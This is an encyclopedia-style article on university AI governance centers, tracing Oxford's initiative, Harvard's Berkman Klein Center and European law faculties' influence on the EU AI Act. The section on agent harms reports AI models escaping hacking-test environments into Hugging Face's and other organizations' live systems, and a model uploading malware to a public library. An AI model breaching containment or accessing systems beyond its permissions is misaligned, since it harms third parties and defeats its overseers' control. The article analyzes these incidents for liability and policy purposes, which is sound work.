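# University Centers for AI Governance and Sociotechnical Safety

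## What university AI governance centers are and how they arose

University AI governance centers are research units that study how societies should make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) and how AI systems affect people. Most belong to a law school, a policy school or an engineering faculty and borrow staff from the others. Their members publish research, help write technical standards and laws, bring academics together with officials and company staff, advise governments and train students.

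The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford does most of these things. Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, lead it jointly. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) lists affiliates in senior posts at the UK AI Safety Institute and at the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products). It also lists a meeting of officials and scientists in New Delhi before India's 2026 AI summit, and training for graduates who want to work in government, industry or civil society. According to the initiative's page at the Oxford Martin School, Oxford researchers also told the British Parliament in evidence that the country cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems.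 These are the university's accounts of its own program, and they are better evidence of access than of influence, because a former colleague in a regulator's office can get a paper read, but outsiders can rarely tell how much it shaped the resulting rule.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center awards no degrees and offers no courses. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it also takes no institutional position on policy, though it encourages its members to argue for their own. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, by contrast, sent the Canadian government nine recommendations on AI transparency under its own name, drawing on the work of 20 affiliated researchers.

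University AI governance centers differ from machine learning labs such as Mila in Montreal, whose researchers build and study learning systems and mostly publish methods. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, works on many of the same policy questions as Oxford's initiative, but is a nonprofit independent of any university. The UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) is part of the British government and tests models for it. People move fairly freely between all of these organizations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, lists Alan Chan under both the think tank and Mila, Peter Wills under both the think tank and Oxford, and Ben Bucknall under Oxford, though he did the work at the think tank. The kind of organization is therefore a poor guide to who does the research. It matters more for who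 funds the work, who sets the agenda and who has the authority to act on a finding.

### Three terms and one hiring model

AI governance means the rules, norms and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. The field includes work in law, politics and economics as well as computer science. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Sociotechnical safety is an approach to judging an AI system's safety by examining the system together with the people, organizations and conditions around it.

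Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes the last of these from system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. In that tradition, safety is a property of the whole system, which includes the model, the software that runs it, the operators, the people subject to its decisions and the goals of the organization that bought it. A model can therefore be reliable, doing the same correct thing every time, and still be part of an unsafe system. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts. He credited them with recognizing the need for system safety but faulted them for then concentrating on technical fixes.

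Hiring illustrates the differences between the three ideas. Suppose an employer uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to score job applicants, and recruiters interview only those the model approves. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models in roughly this role. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview.

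GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the test from 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favored the white name in 953 of those and the Black name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction among human recruiters. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names. Nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those nine results remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gender gap shifted similarly, from 1.92 points in favor of men in the 2023 model to as much as 5.80 points in favor of women in a later one.

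An alignment researcher would want to know what changed inside the models. Gao and colleagues suspect post-training, the stage when developers adjust the behavior of a model that has already learned from its data. That is plausible, but they did not vary the training, and only one model represents the period before 2024. A researcher could test the idea by training the same model in different ways and repeating the audit. They would also have to decide whose intentions count. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of the word. The simplest is that an AI is aligned if it does what we want, which means an employer who wants to discriminate could have a perfectly aligned model.

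A lawyer would ask whether anyone broke the law, who is responsible and what a rejected applicant can prove. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its software weeded out job applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026). Because Workday supplied the tool and other firms did the hiring, the case bears on whether a vendor is liable for its customers' rejections. The judge let the claims proceed but did not find that the software discriminated. The lawyer's answers would also depend on the jurisdiction. New York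 City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so they will need a formal assessment against the Act's requirements and continued monitoring once those duties take effect.

A sociologist would probably watch the recruiters before studying the model. The questions would include whether recruiters ever open an application the model turned down, whether applicants start writing for the machine, who decided how many people to interview, and whether anyone in the company would notice if good candidates stopped getting through. The audit cannot answer these questions because it stops at the model's one-word reply about a fictional candidate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past industrial disasters, takes the criticism much further. Its title refers to a common score for how well a model sorts cases. The paper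 counts model-focused auditing among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which people perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes.

That seems too harsh on this audit, which showed that a bias many people would have assumed was constant had changed direction. But the underlying point holds, because an employer could still build an unfair hiring process around GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model that showed no significant gap on race or gender.

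Technical researchers have moved some way toward the same view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, focuses on technical research rather than policy. Yet it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. It also lists resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, as a separate research area alongside risk assessment, safer development and control.

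### How the centers arose

Several of the centers are older than their interest in AI, and their original concerns still show in the questions they study. In 1973, Paul Doty founded what became Harvard's Belfer Center to revive serious analysis of nuclear dangers and arms control, according to the center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*. European law faculties had information law centers before most households had the internet. The Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam has worked since 1986 and gained official status in 1989. The Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven in Belgium dates from the same year, judging by the thirtieth anniversary that the University of Edinburgh's *Three Decades @ the Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law conference* describes.

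The internet then gave rise to a new type of center. Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain started the Center on Law and Technology at Harvard Law School in 1996, and it took the Berkman name in 1998 after a $5.4 million gift from the family. Its stated aim was to understand cyberspace, including its "need or lack thereof for laws and sanctions", an aim that could also apply to AI.

Princeton followed in 2005 with the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), under the computer scientist Edward Felten. In Princeton University's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005), Felten complained that officials were making important decisions without thoroughly understanding the technology, while engineers often failed to think through the social effects of their work. The center planned to spend 18 months on one problem at a time, such as spam or electronic voting, and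 to finish each with a report and a briefing in Washington.

A separate line of centers began in philosophy. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including AI far more capable than people. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, but concern about such catastrophes continues.

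Foundations and private donors shaped much of what came next. In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation divided $45 million equally among Berkeley, MIT and Stanford for work on cybersecurity policy (Schaffhauser, 2014: *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford*). Berkeley used its share to set up the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), whose first task was to anticipate what "cybersecurity" would mean a few years later.

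After 2016, as machine learning spread through industry, universities began to found institutes that covered AI from the start. Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019. That same year, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the University of Toronto $100 million for a building and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned attention to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* announced the Oxford initiative in September 2023, and the school's director cited dramatic recent advances in AI as a reason. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, a funder that treats advanced AI as a potential danger, recommended a grant of about £4.25 million over four years for a technical program at the initiative,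 according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

| Center | Founded | Host | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center | 1973 | Harvard Kennedy School | How does AI change power and security among states? |
| Institute for Information Law (IViR) | 1989, at work since 1986 | Faculty of Law, University of Amsterdam | How can information law protect fundamental rights? |
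| Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) | 1989 | Faculty of Law, KU Leuven | How must existing law change as technology does? |
| Berkman Klein Center | 1996 | Harvard Law School; university-wide since 2008 | Who answers to the public for digital technology? |
| CITP | 2005 | Princeton's engineering and public affairs schools, jointly | Do claims about a technology hold up, and what follows for policy? |
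| CLTC | 2015 | School of Information, UC Berkeley | Which security problems are coming, and how can organizations manage them? |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute | 2019 | University of Toronto, across faculties | Which institutions keep powerful technology in line with human values? |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | Oxford Martin School | How can governments manage lasting risks from frontier AI? |

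Comparable institutes exist outside the West. Tsinghua University in Beijing has an Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus with members from two Singaporean universities.

Centers with such different starting points disagree, and much of their disagreement is over three questions. One is which harms should get priority. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring or wrongful denial of benefits. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, including mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control over AI. Because regulators have limited staff and lawmakers have limited time, centers that want action on one compete at least partly with centers that want action on the other.

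Another dispute is how much evidence lawmakers need before they write rules. Daniel Weitzner, who led MIT's part of the Hewlett program, told Schaffhauser in 2014 that cybersecurity policy was like environmental policy without a way to measure carbon. The hiring audit gives some support to both sides. A rule based on the 2023 result alone might have targeted a bias that newer models do not show. But the evidence is still unsettled, and employers have been using the tools in the meantime.

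The remaining dispute is whether technical tools can make rules enforceable. A city can order an audit of a hiring model, but someone then has to check that the employer runs the model that passed. Reuel and colleagues use the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that support governance tasks like this, and they concede that many of the tools they describe are still hypothetical.

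## Harvard's Berkman Klein Center: AI as a question of law and public accountability

Software that scores job applicants or criminal defendants has power over them. When an official or a manager makes the decision instead, the person affected can often demand reasons, appeal, complain to a regulator or sue. The Berkman Klein Center takes no institutional position, but its leaders and much of its research start from this comparison. They argue that an organization that hands a decision to a machine should answer to the law, the courts and the public for the result, as other powerful institutions do.

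The case for treating AI as a question of law doesn't depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become, because the power already exists. Courts and agencies have dealt with cars, drugs and financial products without every judge needing to train as an engineer. The main strength of the case is that a company can't drop a legal obligation, as it can a voluntary promise, when keeping it gets expensive. Its weakness is that courts mostly act after the harm, and only if somebody can identify a wrongdoer and is willing to sue.

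### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The center's first large AI program relied less on law than this argument suggests. In January 2017 the center and the MIT Media Lab became the academic anchors of a $27 million fund, the basis of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Harvard Law School described the fund's aim as closing the gap between computing, the social sciences and the humanities. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, each gave $10 million, according to GeekWire. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each.

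About three-quarters of the money therefore came from two technology fortunes. Their owners, Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, also had a formal role in the fund. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists both as principals, alongside Jonathan Zittrain and Urs Gasser of Berkman Klein and Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab.

The first grants totaled $7.6 million and went to nine organizations. The Berkman Klein Center said the grants would amplify the voice of civil society. Most of the money, $5.9 million, went to recipients that included Berkman Klein itself, according to the MIT Media Lab. The grants covered media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles.

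The criminal justice work dealt with risk scores, which judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. The scores estimate from facts such as age and past arrests how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In November 2017, researchers from both institutions wrote to Massachusetts legislators to urge caution about a bill that would introduce such tools. *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), by Barabas, Virza and colleagues including Ito and Zittrain, went further and questioned the purpose of the scores, while most critics focused on whether they were accurate and unbiased. A score that only predicts rearrest gives a judge a reason to detain someone, and detention can itself make later crime more likely. The group wanted statisticians to look for the causes of crime and for measures that reduce it, such as help with getting to court.

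The best-known criticism of the program came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in Ito's group at the Media Lab. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted talk of ethics to avoid enforceable restrictions. Ochigame distinguished three outcomes: voluntary principles, mild regulation that calls for technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban a use. Ochigame argued that companies could accept either of the first two, so they paid for academic work that kept the debate focused on those two.

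This charge fits the initiative's funding better than its output. A fund whose largest donors sit among its principals has an obvious independence problem, even if those donors never intervene. But the risk-score researchers took their objections to a legislature and rejected the idea that a fairer algorithm would be enough. This evidence doesn't show what the same people would have studied with other funding, and media, courts and cars were fairly comfortable subjects for the founder of a professional social network.

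Ito resigned from MIT in September 2019 after reports about the money he had taken from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the initiative lost its leader on the MIT side. Separate work at Harvard replaced the joint program. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* page now has a review of the first two and a half years, followed by a long list of later projects.

### Thirty-six sets of principles

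By the late 2010s, companies, governments and campaign groups were publishing documents that set out principles for AI. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues at Berkman Klein collected 36 of these documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and coded the principles in each by hand. They grouped the principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values.

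Fairness appeared in all 36 documents. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, and even the least common themes, human control and human values, each appeared in 69%. The newer documents tended to cover all eight themes, which the researchers took as a sign that a common core was forming.

They cautioned that stating a principle is far from achieving it. The percentages also can't show what a document's authors meant by fairness, because the coding records only that the document mentions it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect risk score can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. If a given score means the same probability of rearrest in both groups, the average scores of those who are later rearrested, or of those who aren't, must differ between the groups. Two developers could therefore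 sign the same principle, build scores that treat defendants quite differently, and both claim to have followed it. Most of the documents also had no court or regulator to settle such a dispute.

The study is still a useful record of what people were saying in 2019, but it was always weak evidence of what companies would do. Much of the later argument for binding law starts from the gap between what was said and what companies did.

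### Zittrain's argument about agents

The center now focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in the world with little supervision. Zittrain, its faculty director, argued for controlling them in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). This position partly revises his own views. In his earlier book on the future of the internet, he celebrated a network on which anyone could launch anything without a license.

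He begins by defining a system as more "agentic" the higher it scores on three measures. The first is how far it turns a general goal into its own plan, so that its user no longer specifies the steps. The second is how far it can act outside a chat window, for example by placing orders or trades. The third is how long it keeps running after the person who started it has stopped paying attention.

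Next he argues that serious trouble can arise without anyone intending harm. His example is a used book whose price reached about $2.4 million on Amazon. One seller's software apparently set its price 1% below the other's, while the other's set its price about 30% above the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29, every round, which would take a $20 book past $2.4 million in 47 rounds. These programs were trivial, and agents that write their own plans will interact in situations that no designer considered.

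No single organization is responsible for failures like this, so nobody has much reason to prevent them. Zittrain adds that waiting makes them harder to fix. He compares machine learning models to asbestos, a useful material that builders used widely without keeping records, which made it very hard to remove. A regulator who finds a problem in ten years will have the same trouble if nobody knows where the agents are or who launched them. So he wants some modest rules before the evidence is complete.

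He proposes three measures. Agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as a financial adviser does, so that a free shopping assistant can't quietly steer people toward whoever pays it. They should stop after a set number of steps until a human restarts them, an idea he takes from the limit on how many times internet routers will forward a packet of data. And they should carry a label that works like a license plate, letting the authorities trace an agent to a person without making that person's name public. To encourage labeling, lawmakers could cap the liability of people who label their agents.

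The argument for early labeling seems right to the extent that labels are easy to add now and hard to add later. The cap is harder to defend because the victim bears any loss above it, which is an odd result for a position based on accountability. A step limit would stop a forgotten program from running for years, but it would not stop an agent that does its damage in the first hour.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) have since developed the license plate idea in more detail. They describe a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person through a pseudonymous identifier. Depending on the size of the transaction, a shop could ignore the identifier, check that it exists or ask for more information. They also point out that the idea is harder to apply to agents than to cars, because an agent can be copied, split or merged with another. Zittrain and his colleagues took up similar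 questions at a Harvard workshop in March 2026. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026), participants discussed how closely to tether agents to their creators and how to adapt existing law to behavior nobody predicted.

### New leaders and a technical program

Two appointments in the summer of 2025 turned this interest into a research program. Alex Pascal, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, became executive director. Josh Joseph, who had taught a course on agents and the law with Zittrain, became the center's first Chief AI Scientist. Joseph's job was to measure and guide the agency of AI systems and to build an in-house research operation (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The center also closed its three-year Institute for Rebooting Social Media that year, according to its 2025 report.

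Joseph (2026) recalls that on the first day of the spring 2025 course, an agent ordered cookies for the class and kept trying to have them delivered to Portugal. By January 2026, Joseph thought coding agents were better than most junior engineers at writing code and running experiments. One of the center's projects now looks for changes in a model's loyalty, meaning whether it follows its user's instructions or those its provider trained into it. If the method works, it would give a court or regulator some way to check the duty that Zittrain wants.

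A more ambitious proposal is to regulate agency itself. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) divide agency into three parts: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how hard it keeps trying when something blocks it). They propose a slider for adjusting each part.

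Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical model, to find a direction v in which h shifts as the language model becomes, for example, more persistent. Adding a multiple of v to h, giving h + αv, should then change that behavior. A second probe measures the result, and a controller adjusts α until the measurement matches a target between −1 and 1. The method adapts TalkTuner, a dashboard for viewing and changing a chatbot's assumptions about its user.

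Boddy and Joseph argue that such a measure would allow regulators to require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and impose a ceiling on all developers. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

All of this is still a proposal. The paper reports no experiments and acknowledges that the approach needs testing. Agency may not separate from capability as cleanly as hoped, because a more capable model may persist longer simply by seeing more ways around an obstacle. It is also unclear how to set the sliders. The paper suggests that agents in critical infrastructure might combine little independence with high persistence, for reliability, but persistence is especially undesirable in a system that treats a security barrier as one more obstacle.

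The center's wider agenda is more varied. *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026* (2026) lists a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) working on enforcement of the EU's AI Act, an engineer studying how to control agents that behave maliciously, and a retired Microsoft engineer mapping the vocabularies in which AI's enthusiasts, safety advocates and skeptics talk past one another.

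### Ordinary regulation and company constitutions

In an interview with Farrar, *Harvard Expert* (2026), Pascal asked why we should treat AI differently from other products. He thinks policymakers should say what the technology is for, then set incentives and means of accountability to match. In his view, they don't need deep technical knowledge to do this, because their expertise is in people and what matters to them. He takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks it gets disproportionate attention, given that most people will encounter AI in health care, work, education and finance. He cites social media as a warning of what happens when governments wait for certainty.

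In the same answer, though, Pascal said that truly autonomous agents worried him. Ordinary product regulation works best when a maker can describe what the product will do, and agents are useful largely because their makers don't have to. Pascal could reply that incentives still work, since a company that pays for the damage its agents cause will take more care whether or not it can predict the details. That reply depends on whether the company does have to pay.

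Companies are also writing their own rules. In September 2026 the center held a discussion of AI "constitutions", documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave. Larkin, in *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), reports that Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer who advises the center, were among more than a dozen outside reviewers of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic conceded that Claude doesn't always follow the document. In one case an Anthropic model wrongly concluded that it was on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library.

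Zittrain pointed out at the event that Anthropic doesn't present the document as a constitution in the law-school sense. From the center's point of view, that is the main limitation. Outside reviewers can improve the document, but the company picks the reviewers and can amend it, and people harmed by the model gain no right to enforce it.

Lawyers may have more to offer on how to write such documents. According to Lawfare, Claude's constitution explains at length what honesty is and why it matters, whereas a rulebook would simply order the model to be honest. Harvard Law School's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society* page lists an autumn 2026 center event on "Rules, Cases, and Interpretation", which covered what law can teach about when a system should use judgment because its instructions are unclear. This topic is close to legal alignment, the use of legal rules and methods to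 guide how AI systems behave.

### When an agent causes harm that nobody intended

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, some of them broke out of the test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that earlier AI hacking had involved a criminal who wanted the break-in and some human direction, but this incident apparently involved neither. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during similar tests.

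The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, is the obvious law to try. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish ask whether it could apply to a company in this position. The statute's central offenses require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorization. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and the model isn't a legal person that could be charged. A prosecutor might argue that anyone who sets a hacking system to work intends what it does, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of "intends". In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026), Sokhansanj also finds that the statute assumes human intent and concludes that Congress may need to act.

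Civil liability is more promising because negligence requires no intent. A victim would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable developer would do, and so caused a foreseeable loss. "Reasonable" is hard to define in a field with few settled practices. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, had already named industry standards and the "state of mind" of agents as likely points of dispute. OpenAI's developers hadn't anticipated the escape, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* But a company that tests whether a system can break into computers has some reason to expect that it might try, and after July any developer will find it much harder to use surprise as a defense.

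Weinstock thinks the law's treatment of dogs is a useful model for AI agents. As he told Roden in *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?* (2026), you can sue the owner of a Pomeranian that bites you, but if a wolf bites you there is nobody to sue. He and his colleagues rate agents by how domesticated and how dangerous they are. The models that attacked Hugging Face look most like a wolf that somebody was keeping. Under American common law, the keeper of a wild animal generally pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. A court that accepted the comparison could hold a developer liable without proof of fault. That would extend the rule considerably, though, because it covers physical injury and damage, while a hacked company's losses are mostly financial.

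The answer also depends on how many parties are involved. OpenAI built, owned and ran the models in July, so it was the only plausible defendant. If a small business had rented one company's agent, running on another company's model, each of the three could blame the others. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Kolt approaches such cases through principal-agent theory, the economics of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. The theory helps explain why supervision fails, but a court would still have to decide how much each party owes.

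So negligence law probably covers the July case, strict liability is less certain to, and the criminal statute fits it poorly. No court is likely to settle the question soon on these facts, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company wouldn't sue for now and called for a change in the law instead. Relying on courts is therefore a practical weakness, since the best test case so far has no plaintiff. Regulators could act without one, and Johnson, in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating FTC rules and new federal legislation as well as the hacking statute.

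California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to disclose "critical safety incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, found it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach met those states' definitions.

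## European university law centers and the making of EU AI law

American law left the response to the Hugging Face breach mostly to whoever was willing to sue. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has since filed suit under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. European law faculties have spent much of the past decade working on an alternative, in which a statute imposes duties before harm occurs and a regulator can act without a plaintiff.

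Scholars at these centers argue that societies should govern AI through fundamental rights that people can enforce. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects rights including privacy, equal treatment and access to a court, but it mainly binds governments and EU institutions. It affects companies chiefly through legislation, so the scholars care a great deal about how legislators word it. They try to shape the text while it is a draft, interpret it once it is law and criticize it throughout.

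The approach avoids a long argument over which values AI should respect, because Europe's parliaments and courts have already adopted a list of rights. The difficulty is turning those rights into technical requirements. The EU's AI Act attempts this with the methods of product-safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), describing the Act as "product legislation." A test can show whether a lift holds its rated load, but whether a welfare agency's fraud detector wrongly accuses too many single mothers is a matter of judgment, and somebody needs the standing to raise it.

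### What the centers contributed

Much of the work at KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) is legal interpretation. Peggy Valcke of KU Leuven co-edited a 2024 commentary on the Act, a reference for judges and company lawyers when a clause is unclear. CiTiP researchers also joined colleagues from VUB and Bocconi University in answering the European Commission's questions about which systems count as high-risk. Their answers, in d.pia.lab's *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025), address how the Act's category for biometric systems fits with other laws. The document records their input but doesn't show whether the Commission changed anything as a result.

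Scholars' interpretations of the law are not binding, as the best-known work from the Oxford Internet Institute illustrates. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people no right to have a particular automated decision explained. The AI Act later created such a right for significant decisions that rely on high-risk systems. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a refused phone contract, that the GDPR does contain a right to an explanation. The 2017 article made the apparent gap in the GDPR well known, but this does not show that it caused the AI Act's new right.

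The same caution applies to Amsterdam's IViR. In early 2023, Natali Helberger, a professor there, and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that the draft Act couldn't handle ChatGPT well because it sorted systems by their intended use, and a chatbot has no single use. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. But member states had already added general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, so the scholars and legislators may have noticed the same problem independently.

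### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

Academic influence on the AI Act is easiest to document in the Act's earliest stages. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and, in the explanatory memorandum, traced its requirements for high-risk systems to these guidelines.

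The academics in the group shared that influence with industry. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that it had softened his "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow, into "critical concerns". He called the result ethics washing. Two years later the Commission proposed banning some uses outright, including social scoring by public authorities, which was part of what his side had wanted.

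The 2021 proposal put most of its duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing, and let most of them check their own compliance. Some of the sharpest criticism came from Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven, who had coordinated the expert group's work for the Commission, and Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham, who had been a member of the group. With colleagues, they argued in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021) that the draft did too little to protect fundamental rights and gave people affected by AI systems no remedy. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. Consumer and civil rights groups had also wanted this, so it is hard to tell how much the paper influenced the change.

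### The fundamental rights impact assessment

In its 2019 guidelines, the expert group recommended a fundamental rights impact assessment wherever an AI system might endanger such rights, but the 2021 proposal left this out. An organization carrying out the assessment has to identify whom the system could affect, which of their rights are at risk and what it will do about those risks. The reasoning is that a developer can test a model in general, but only the organization using it knows, for example, that half its clients can't read the language of the appeal form.

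The European Parliament put the assessment back in June 2023, as Article 29a of its version of the Act. Avaaz's campaign letter *Human rights in the AI Act* describes the article as covering all state and private uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Parliament then had to negotiate a common text with the member states, whose version did not require the assessment.

On 12 September 2023 the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research center at VUB, published an appeal to keep and strengthen Parliament's provision on fundamental rights impact assessments. Its text and signatories appear in *Norma UE su AI, “appello urgente per una solida valutazione d’impatto sui diritti fondamentali”* (Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani, 2023). Els Kindt of CiTiP signed, as did professors from Leiden, Bologna, Oxford and dozens of other universities. By the end of the month ANSA (2023) counted more than 150 signatories.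 They wanted the duty to apply to both public and private organizations and set four conditions for a sound assessment. That December, legislators agreed on a narrower duty, which is now Article 27 of the Act.

| What the academics asked for | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A duty on public and private users of AI | A duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
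| Clear parameters for judging effects on rights | A list of topics to cover, with a questionnaire from the AI Office to follow |
| Meaningful public summaries of the results | Notice to a market surveillance authority; only public authorities must also file a summary in an EU database |
| Participation by affected people, especially vulnerable ones | No duty; a recital suggests involving them where appropriate |
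| Involvement of public authorities in the assessment or in audits | Notice after the assessment, with no approval needed |

The duty's narrower scope matters most. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services that private bodies may provide. The list does not include ordinary private employers. A city government that scores job applicants with a language model will therefore have to assess in advance how it could affect their rights, while a supermarket chain using the same model on far more applicants will not. The supermarket still has other duties under the Act, such as human oversight. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* adds that the duty to assess effects on rights excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity.

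The appeal is unlikely to be the origin of Article 27. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People’s Rights* (2023) shows that 150 civil society organizations had demanded mandatory assessments two months earlier. Parliament's wording was older still, and Lawrence-Archer had analyzed it in August in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (2023). The academics were defending text that had already been proposed, and they may have helped to save part of it. According to Tafani's announcement, *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, many signatories already advised national and European institutions, so some of their influence probably left no public record.

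Alessandro Mantelero, one of the three organizers, later worked with the Catalan data protection authority on a practical method for these assessments. That influence is easier to trace and may matter more, since the law leaves so much of the assessments' content open.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks on the scale of the whole EU market. The Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. The Code of Practice turns these duties into concrete steps. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies.

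The AI Office called for participants in July 2024. It then appointed chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Werner, 2024) lists four working groups: transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and internal risk management.

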